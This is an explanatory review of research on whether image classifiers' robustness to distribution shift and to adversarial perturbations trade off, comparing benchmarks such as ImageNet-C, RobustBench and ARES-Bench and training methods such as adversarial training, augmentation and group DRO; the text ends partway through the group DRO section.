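# Do robustness to distribution shift and robustness to adversarial attack trade off in image classifiers?

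## The two kinds of robustness and what a trade-off between them would mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets these weights by reducing a loss (a numerical measure of error) on labelled example images. The network computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier as dividing that space into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the set of points where these regions meet.

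Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images. This accuracy does not measure two kinds of failure. The first is failure under distribution shift, a difference between training and test images that no attacker has chosen. For example, if nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs were swimming, the classifier may label a duck in a meadow "landbird". The second is failure on adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to make the classifier mislabel them. An attacker could start with a photograph of the duck that the classifier labels correctly and flip the label by changing pixel values by amounts too small to see.

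A classifier can be robust to distribution shift but not to adversarial attack, or the reverse, and a method that improves one kind of robustness might improve, worsen or not affect the other. A better-known dispute is about robustness and ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images from the training source. That dispute is separate, but it repeatedly complicates the question of how the two kinds of robustness are related.

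### Distribution shift and its measures

Common corruptions are synthetic distortions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast. The standard test set is ImageNet-C, which applies them at several strengths to the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The score is an average over corruption types and strengths. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that no attacker is trying to change the classifier's decision.

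Natural distribution shifts appear in newly collected, unmodified images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used several test sets of such images, including ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the original ImageNet process, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. It also used ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one network got wrong. Researchers describe ImageNet-A as adversarially filtered, but nobody altered its pixels, so it measures robustness to distribution shift, not to attack.

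The duck in the meadow is a case of a broken spurious correlation. The bird's shape is a core feature, which determines the label. Water is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data without determining it. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) gives a similar example of a fish on a grass field, which a network may label as a rabbit. The usual test set for this failure is Waterbirds, which combines pictures of birds with land and water backgrounds so that most but not all training birds have the expected background.

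Average accuracy can hide such a failure almost completely. Worst-group accuracy reveals it. To measure it, researchers divide the test images into groups by label and spurious feature, compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 432 | 96% |
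| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 928 | 92.8% |

Average accuracy is 92.8% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would still average 90%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Natural shifts raise a different difficulty. A model with better ordinary accuracy tends to do better on a shifted test set as well, so a high score there may only reflect a better model all round. Taori and colleagues, whose comparison of 204 models introduced the measure, therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

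$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

$\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected at a given ordinary accuracy, which they estimated by fitting a line to the rescaled accuracies of models without special robustness training.

In their illustration, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. To complete the example, suppose the baseline predicts 65% under shift for a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test, and 80% for one that scores 90%. Model A's effective robustness is then +10 percentage points and model B's is −4, even though B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

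A training method that turned B into A would raise effective robustness by 14 points but lower accuracy under shift by one point. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method produces, and say that a useful method should improve both. Two researchers could disagree about whether a method helped in the same experiment if one reported effective robustness and the other reported accuracy under shift.

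### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible without exceeding a set size:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker seeks a large loss as a way to get a wrong label, and the attack succeeds when the classifier returns one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image that the classifier gets wrong and that differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from an original it got right.

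The subscript $p$ indicates the norm, which measures the size of the change. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. Croce and colleagues limit the change to 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and to 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 means that each value may change by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

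These budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 8/255 uses the whole L-infinity budget and produces an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attack that changes a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget, but the change is about 16 times the L-infinity budget. Resistance to one of these attacks therefore does not guarantee resistance to the other, and a statement about "adversarial robustness" is incomplete unless it specifies the norm and the budget.

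Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common way to search for the worst change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which indicates for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. They move every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, they replace it with the nearest image inside, and then they repeat the procedure. For an L-infinity budget the update is

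$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ denotes the return to the allowed region. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for large networks, so researchers attack the classifier and measure the share of images it still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. The bound can be loose. Croce and Hein found PGD ineffective against one CIFAR-10 model until they divided the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions. The original scores were so extreme that the gradients PGD relies on had vanished.

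Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points. It is still in use, for example at several L-infinity budgets in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). But its result is also an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% that AutoAttack cut to 18.5%, and that 30 restarts of Square Attack then cut to 7.4%. The reliability of any finding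 that a training method "also improved adversarial robustness" therefore depends on the strength of the attack used to test it.

The main defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Standard training minimises average loss on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss that remains after the attacker has done the worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

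The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. At each step they run PGD on the current batch of images against the current weights, then update the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. They compute a new attack each time because the network's weak points change with its weights. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The method lowers accuracy on unmodified images, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that training against one type of change may not protect against another.

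### Four readings of "trade-off"

The claim that the two kinds of robustness trade off can be about existing models, training methods, the best results achieved so far, or what is possible at all. These versions need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

As a claim about existing models, a trade-off means that classifiers that are more robust to distribution shift tend to be less robust to adversarial attack. The evidence would be a negative correlation between the two across a large and varied collection of models. The analysis has to account for ordinary accuracy, which can by itself raise or lower both robustness scores. It also has to account for training method, because a collection that mixes standardly and adversarially trained models may show a correlation that reflects only the difference between the two groups and is absent within each. Even from a strong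 correlation, an engineer cannot infer what retraining will do to a model.

Testing whether improving one kind of robustness harms the other requires an intervention. Researchers change one thing, such as adding corrupted images to the training set, keep the architecture and the rest of the data fixed, and measure both kinds of robustness before and after. There is a trade-off in this sense if the method improves the kind it targets and harms the other. The result may well depend on direction. For example, adversarial training could increase reliance on backgrounds even if training against background reliance had no effect on adversarial vulnerability. The result also applies only to the shift, attack and training method tested, since there is no good reason to expect fog, a change of background and an L2 attack to behave alike.

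A frontier is a stronger claim, that no known model exceeds certain combinations of the two robustness scores, even if each known method could be improved. Along the frontier, models with more of one kind of robustness have always had less of the other. Supporting this claim requires a broad search that includes the strongest available methods, and a single model beyond the frontier refutes it. Frontiers of this sort do move. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, in a copy from April 2026, the highest-ranked entry from 2021 has 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, while the top entry, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%. These figures compare adversarial robustness with ordinary accuracy rather than with robustness to distribution shift, but they show that one year's best results are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

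Only a proof could establish that no classifier in a given class is robust to both distribution shift and adversarial attack. It would have to specify the class, the distribution of images, the shift and the attack budget, and its weakness would be how far its assumptions are from real photographs. Human vision gives some reason to doubt that any general impossibility holds for everyday images. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and researchers choose the usual attack budgets so that the true label stays the same. This does not settle whether a network can learn from a given training set to be robust to both, which is probably the more practical question.

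### The floor effect

In many experiments on this subject, researchers train a classifier to withstand some distribution shift, attack it at a usual budget, and find robust accuracy "unchanged". That result is often almost uninformative because robust accuracy was zero to begin with. RobustBench lists a standardly trained CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and an older copy of the leaderboard lists the same model at 0.00% for an L2 budget of 0.5. An experiment that starts from zero cannot detect harm, and it can detect a benefit only if the classifier now withstands attacks at the full budget on some images.

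For example, the smallest L-infinity change that fools a classifier on a typical photograph might be 0.4/255 for one model and 1.2/255 for another (the numbers are again invented). The second model takes three times as large a change to fool, but both score zero at an attack budget of 8/255. A budget of 1/255 would clearly show the difference between them.

The same floor distorts comparisons across models. If every standardly trained classifier scores zero, the variation in robust accuracy comes almost entirely from the adversarially trained ones, and a correlation over the whole collection is little evidence about ordinary networks. Taori and colleagues included L-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 in their tests, well below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. If the budget is too small, though, robust accuracy approaches ordinary accuracy, and a difference between two models may have nothing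 to do with attacks. Plotting accuracy over a range of budgets avoids both problems.

The other option is to drop the budget and measure the size of the smallest successful change for each image, which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the average of this distance over all images as an alternative definition of adversarial robustness, one that does not depend on the strength of any particular attacker. With this average, researchers can detect a small gain or loss in a network that scores zero at every usual budget. But a real attack may not find the smallest successful change, so the measured distance tends to be too large. A training method that only obstructs the attack will therefore appear to have moved the boundary farther from the images.

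## Whether the two kinds of robustness rise together across trained models

Across large collections of trained ImageNet models, robustness to distribution shift and robustness to attack are nearly uncorrelated, but the trend differs between groups of models. Among models of one architecture without adversarial training, accuracy on common corruptions and accuracy under very small L-infinity attacks tend to rise together. Adversarial training improves robustness to attack and usually lowers accuracy on corruptions and on new photographs, though it often raises accuracy on drawings. The overall correlation therefore depends heavily on which models a collection includes.

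### Natural shifts and attacks in 204 models

The widest comparison is still that of Taori and colleagues (2020), which covers 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. It included 78 standard models, 86 with an explicit robustness method such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. Its PGD attacks used small budgets of at most 2/255 in L-infinity and 0.1 and 0.5 in L2.

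Ordinary accuracy closely predicted accuracy under natural shift. The line fitted to the standard models had an r² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of single video frames.

To remove the influence of ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues compared measures of effective robustness among the nonstandard models. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to common corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Knowing that a model resisted attacks unusually well for its accuracy was practically no help in predicting whether it would do unusually well on newly collected photographs. But hardly any model did unusually well on those photographs. Even among the models trained on much more data, the largest gain they report for an accurate model was 2.1 percentage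 points over the line. With so little variation, one would expect a correlation near zero whether or not the two kinds of robustness are linked.

Models differed more on some other natural shifts. In one test, the researchers took a video frame and the frames around it, which look nearly identical to a person, and scored the model on whichever frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models beat the accuracy expected from their performance on the original frames by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. This test resembles an adversarial attack because both look for the worst case among nearly identical images.

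Adversarially trained ResNet-50s (widely used convolutional networks with 50 layers) lost less accuracy when the frame changed, but they started from a lower accuracy. On the worst frames, they were on average still less accurate than the same network without adversarial training, by 8.5 points in the first video set and 0.7 points in the second.

On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. AdvProp, which also trains on attacked images, produced the most accurate model on ImageNet-R among those trained without extra data, at 57.8%. So already in 2020, the relation between the two kinds of robustness depended on the type of natural shift. The two showed no visible relation on newly collected photographs,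 but a positive one on neighbouring video frames and on renditions after allowing for ordinary accuracy.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

The 204 models differ in both architecture and training, and either could affect both kinds of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, held architecture fixed by using 48 ResNet-50s as their main models, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. Fifteen come from a series of adversarial training runs with L2 or L-infinity budgets, including one run with a budget of zero. The other 33 include models trained with corrupted or stylised images, models first trained on unlabelled images, and models trained with newer recipes.

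The attack was 40 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.5/255, one-eighth of the usual ImageNet budget. Gavrikov and Keuper chose this smaller budget because models without adversarial training are so vulnerable, and it avoids a floor effect, since the ordinary ResNet-50 still labels 18.4% of the attacked images correctly. However, the search is rather crude. Each step is 2/255, four times the whole budget, so the attack can only jump between the extremes of its allowed range. A stronger attack would probably lower many of the scores.

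They measured association with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two tests and runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Ordinary ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks, excluding the attack and a test set of stylised images. Accuracy under attack had no statistically significant correlation with most of these benchmarks.

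Gavrikov and Keuper warn that adversarially trained models often follow different trends from other models. The table shows how much this matters for the relation between the two kinds of robustness. It gives the rank correlation between accuracy under their attack and accuracy on two shifted test sets, calculated from the accuracies they publish for each model.

| Models | ImageNet-C (corruptions) | ImageNet-R (renditions) |
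|---|---|---|
| All 48 | −0.19 | 0.26 |
| 33 without adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 15 from the adversarial training series | −0.28 | 0.88 |

Neither figure for the whole collection is statistically significant. But among the 33 models without adversarial training, those that handle corruptions or renditions better also tend to withstand small attacks better. Of these, the two with the highest accuracy under attack (50.7% and 48.3%) were both trained with noise. The pattern for corruptions disappears when the adversarially trained models are included, because most of them have high accuracy under attack but middling or low accuracy on ImageNet-C.

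Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy under attack first rises and then falls as the training budget grows. The model trained at an L-infinity budget of 1/255 labels 66.4% of attacked images correctly, and the one trained at 8/255 labels 52.6% correctly. The second model scores lower because its ordinary accuracy is lower (54.5%, against 72.0% for the first), not because it is easier to fool. It keeps about 96% of its correct answers under attack, while the first keeps about 92%. When the attack budget is this small, the score of a model trained at a large budget mostly reflects its ordinary accuracy.

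Similarly, the adversarially trained model classifies fewer corrupted images correctly mainly because it is less accurate overall. The ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 scores 33.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 41.1% for the ordinary one, but those scores are 53% and 54% of the models' respective accuracies on uncorrupted images.

Another trend held only in the adversarial series, where accuracy under attack was highest for models with a shape bias of about 0.5 and lower on either side. Gavrikov and Keuper add that their adversarially trained models are very alike, because the training runs differed only in the attacker's settings. The 15 models are therefore much weaker evidence than 15 independently developed ones would be.

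### Standard and adversarially trained versions of the same architecture

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim of a trade-off in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. From ARES-Bench, their benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, they conclude that there is "an inherent tradeoff between adversarial and natural robustness for the same model architecture". They use "natural robustness" to mean accuracy on unattacked test images under either natural or synthetic shift. Their evidence is a set of model pairs, one model given standard training and the other adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

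Three of these pairs appear below. Swin-B and ViT-B are Transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another instead of relying on local filters as convolutional networks do. ImageNet-V shows objects from unusual viewpoints, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of photographs with that of paintings. All figures are accuracies in per cent except the ImageNet-C scores, which compare the model's errors with those of an older network, AlexNet. Higher ImageNet-C scores are better.

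| Model and training | Ordinary | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Stylized | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.9 | 17.9 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 23.3 | 35.4 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 66.1 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 40.3 | 13.2 | 21.8 |
| Swin-B, standard | 83.4 | 25.5 | 35.8 | 20.2 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 17.9 | 32.4 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.8 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 22.7 | 39.3 |
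| ViT-B, standard | 75.8 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 10.9 | 23.7 |
| ViT-B, adversarial | 73.4 | 12.7 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.2 | 35.7 |

Under AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 test images, the three adversarially trained models in the table reached 34.1%, 57.3% and 49.7%. The benchmark has 11 such pairs in all. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V in every pair, and the ImageNet-C score in ten of them. It raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet in every pair, on ImageNet-R in ten and on sketches in eight. (The rise on ImageNet-A for ResNet-50 means little, because ResNet-50 is the network whose errors define that test set.)

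Liu and colleagues report these exceptions themselves. They argue that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape, which helps when the style of the image changes but not with new viewpoints or unusual objects. They also say that the general decline does not apply to ViT. Their data therefore support a trade-off for most architectures on some shifts, but there are too many exceptions to call it "inherent".

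The average they report for each model also makes the decline look larger than it is, because three of its ten test sets are ordinary ImageNet images, relabelled ones, and ImageNetV2, which they class as unshifted. For ResNet-50, the average falls from 34.1 to 30.2 over all ten sets, but from 17.1 to 15.7 over the seven shifted ones. Over those seven, the average also falls for Swin-B, from 32.0 to 27.9, but rises for ViT-B, from 19.9 to 25.2.

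The result also depends on whether the models compared have similar ordinary accuracy. After adversarial training, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, has an ordinary accuracy of 77.1%, close to the 77.3% of a standard ResNet-101. It is slightly worse than the ResNet on ObjectNet (16.5% against 19.1%) and on unusual viewpoints (11.5% against 13.6%), but better on the other five sets, sometimes by a wide margin (56.8% against 38.7% on ImageNet-R). Compared with a standard ConvNeXt-B, the adversarially trained model is worse on four of the seven sets. This comparison is the relevant one for an engineer who has already chosen an architecture. The comparison with ResNet-101 is closer to effective robustness, but it mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of a newer network.

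An earlier experiment on pairs of this kind reached a different verdict, that the two properties are independent. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish in ImageNet photographs. Their robustness score for a perturbation $\phi$ allows for ordinary accuracy by dividing by it:

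$$R^{\phi} = \frac{A_{\phi}}{A_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

$A_{\phi}$ is accuracy on the perturbed images and $A_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is accuracy on the unmodified ones. A score of 1 means that the perturbation does not reduce the model's accuracy.

Laugros and colleagues trained one network on all ten of their perturbations, which included noise, blur, changes of contrast and colour, rotation and partly hidden objects. Its mean score on them rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Against PGD computed on the network itself, with L-infinity budgets equivalent to about 1/255 to 13/255, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. Both scores are near zero, so this is another case of the floor effect. They also tested adversarial examples computed on a different network, which are much weaker. Under PGD of this kind, both networks scored 0.73. Because these scores are well above the floor, they are better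 evidence that training on the perturbations had no effect on adversarial robustness, though only for attacks prepared without access to the model.

In the other direction, a network adversarially trained with PGD had the same mean score on the ten perturbations as the standard one, 0.85. The individual scores did change:

| Perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
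| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the mean, large gains on noise and blur cancelled losses on contrast, brightness and translation. "Independent" describes this result poorly, because adversarial training considerably affected robustness to half of the perturbations. The mean also depends on which perturbations are included. Laugros and colleagues kept one type of noise and one type of blur because robustness to one noise carried over to the others, and likewise for blurs. They point out that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs. If their average counted noise three times and blur four times, the standard network would score 0.83 and the adversarially trained one 0.88, so adversarial training would seem to help against corruptions.

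### Why these correlations cannot settle causation

Differences in model size and architecture can produce a strong correlation between the two kinds of robustness without any direct link between them. Across the 19 adversarially trained models in ARES-Bench, which range from small ResNets to large Transformers, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and ImageNet-C score have a rank correlation of 0.98, calculated from the published results. In Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50 series, the rank correlation was −0.28. The two studies also differ in attacks and training budgets, but the variation in architecture and size among the 19 models probably matters more, because larger and newer networks do better on nearly everything, including ordinary images. The 0.98 correlation is compatible with adversarial training making a given network worse on corruptions, as it does in most of the benchmark's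 pairs.

Researchers can try to subtract the influence of ordinary accuracy. One method is the partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities $A$ and $B$ vary together once a third, $C$, has been allowed for:

$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

Among the 33 ResNet-50s without adversarial training, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy on ImageNet-C was 0.66. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy under attack and 0.59 with accuracy on ImageNet-C. Controlling for ordinary accuracy gives a partial correlation of about 0.53, so differences in ordinary accuracy explain only some of the association.

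Adjusting for ordinary accuracy can reverse a conclusion. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of shifts whose strength varies continuously, includes several sizes of the DeiT3 Transformer. The larger models were more accurate under shift, but after the adjustment, the correlation between size and accuracy under shift was −0.36.

But adjusting for ordinary accuracy can hide a real effect of adversarial training if the training lowers accuracy under shift by lowering ordinary accuracy. The unadjusted comparison is therefore the relevant one for judging what adversarial training does to a deployed classifier. The adjusted comparison is more useful for finding out whether the two kinds of robustness have anything in common beyond general quality.

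The attack budget can also change how the models rank. Earlier benchmarks disagreed about whether Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' different budgets. They found a similar reversal between two adversarially trained ResNet-152s. The one trained against larger attacks was less accurate at 4/255 (41.0% against 46.7%) but more accurate at 8/255. The correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy on any shifted test set would change with the budget, even for the same models. At a usual budget, the 33 ResNet-50s without adversarial training would probably all score close to zero, and the positive relation among them would not show.

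Even when two kinds of robustness are correlated, training for one does not always improve the other. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images was among the better predictors of accuracy on new photographs. But models trained on such images showed no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

Later work has mostly compared shifts with other shifts. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated more than 100,000 models trained or prompted with 26 methods. Their shifts included spurious correlations and attribute values missing from the training data, such as a new colour. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic corruptions transferred much more weakly to natural shifts, after controlling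 for standard accuracy. Neither result justifies assuming that the same pattern holds for attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a benchmark of nine properties of image classifiers, scores adversarial robustness, corruption robustness and robustness to other shifts separately.

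## What training against distribution shift does to adversarial vulnerability

Training a classifier to cope with distribution shift rarely makes it robust to adversarial perturbations of the size usually tested, though some forms of augmentation help against much smaller ones. The effect of methods that target spurious correlations is less certain. Theory gives reason to expect that they increase adversarial vulnerability in some cases, but few studies have attacked the resulting models directly, so the evidence for this part of the supposed trade-off is indirect.

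### Augmentation and the removal of texture

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Some of it is meant to make networks rely less on texture, such as fur or brickwork, and more on shape. The motivation came from the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues, in which each image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, for example the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly answer "cat" and convolutional networks mostly answer "elephant", as Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel recount in *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024). The usual summary of the test is the shape bias:

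$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{correct shape answers}}{\text{correct shape answers} + \text{correct texture answers}}$$

The shape bias formula ignores every image that the network assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. Suppose one network gives 150 shape answers and 450 texture answers on 1,000 images, and another gives 60 of each. The second has twice the shape bias (50% against 25%) but recognises fewer shapes. Hoak and colleagues add that the images contain far more texture than ordinary photographs, which may exaggerate the preference for texture.

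To make networks rely less on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the label. Texture then no longer predicted the label, so the network had to use shape. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) report in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* that networks trained on these stylised images beat ordinary ones on most of the image distortions in the original study. This led to the hypothesis that a stronger shape bias makes a network more robust.

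To test whether robustness to distribution shift rises with shape bias, Golpayegani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations in turn and measured its accuracy on 17 shifted test sets. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but fell on noise, blur and similar degradations. Shape bias is therefore a poor predictor even of robustness to shift. Its connection to adversarial robustness is weaker still, and Hoak and colleagues describe the idea that texture bias contributes to adversarial vulnerability as a hypothesis.

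Shape-texture debiased training, a later method, also uses images with conflicting cues, but it takes the textures from other objects instead of paintings. The network has to label both the shape and the texture, so it can't ignore either. Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, compared it with their own method, ELEAS, which lays the edges of one image over the shuffled patches of another and keeps the label of the first. The table gives accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives an error score (lower is better). ViT-S is a small Transformer.

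| Network and training | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4 | 2.0 | 36.2 | 23.5 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-50, debiased | 76.9 | 3.3 | 40.8 | 28.3 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50, ELEAS | 77.1 | 5.4 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 58.5 |
| ViT-S, standard | 74.6 | 16.6 | 36.1 | 33.2 | 55.1 |
| ViT-S, debiased | 76.4 | 27.4 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 42.2 |
| ViT-S, ELEAS | 80.6 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 34.7 | 41.5 |

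Both methods improve nearly every score, and neither lowers ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, so the gains on it are not evidence about robustness to attacks, although Tripathi and colleagues describe them as robustness to "naturally occurring adversarial examples".

AugMix is a more general augmentation. It applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing the number of colours, to copies of a training image and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its predictions for the original and the blended versions differ. Adversarial training also rewards stable predictions, but it searches for the worst change instead of drawing changes at random. A network that is stable under almost every random change can still fail on one that an attacker finds.

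The evidence on how augmented networks perform under attack varies with the attack budget. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of perturbation, and it gained almost no protection against PGD at L-infinity budgets of about 1/255 or more. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 33 ResNet-50s that had no adversarial training, some of which had trained on stylised or corrupted images. At the smaller budget of 0.5/255, the networks that were more accurate on corrupted images also tended to be more accurate under attack.

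This is fairly good evidence that augmentation doesn't generally make networks more vulnerable to attacks with small budgets. It doesn't isolate the effect of AugMix, stylised images or debiased training, because a correlation over 33 networks could hold even if one of these methods had the opposite effect. Isolating each effect would require comparing the same network trained with and without the method, over a range of budgets.

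The strength of the attack matters too. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

PGD takes many smaller steps, so it can defeat a network that withstands FGSM at the same perturbation budget. A robustness gain shown only under FGSM may reflect a loss surface on which a single step goes in the wrong direction.

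*Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) adds training images made with a latent diffusion model, a type of image generator, to help a classifier handle a new domain (a source or style of images absent from its training data). When attacked on images from the new domain, the resulting classifiers were more accurate than those trained with classic augmentation or with MixUp, which blends pairs of images. This held for FGSM with changes of various sizes and for PGD with various numbers of steps. This is a clear case of a method against shift that did not make classifiers worse under attack. But the comparison uses accuracy after the attack, so a classifier that was already more accurate on the new domain had an advantage even if it was just as easy to fool.

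### Weighting the worst group

Augmentation leaves a spurious correlation in place if the altered copies keep it. A rotated photograph of a duck on a pond still shows water. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) deals with the correlation directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training images into groups by label and spurious feature, and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

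$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

$P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. In Waterbirds, the four groups are landbirds on land (3,498 training images), landbirds on water (184), waterbirds on water (1,057) and waterbirds on land (56). Standard training can almost ignore the last group, because its 56 images barely affect the average loss.

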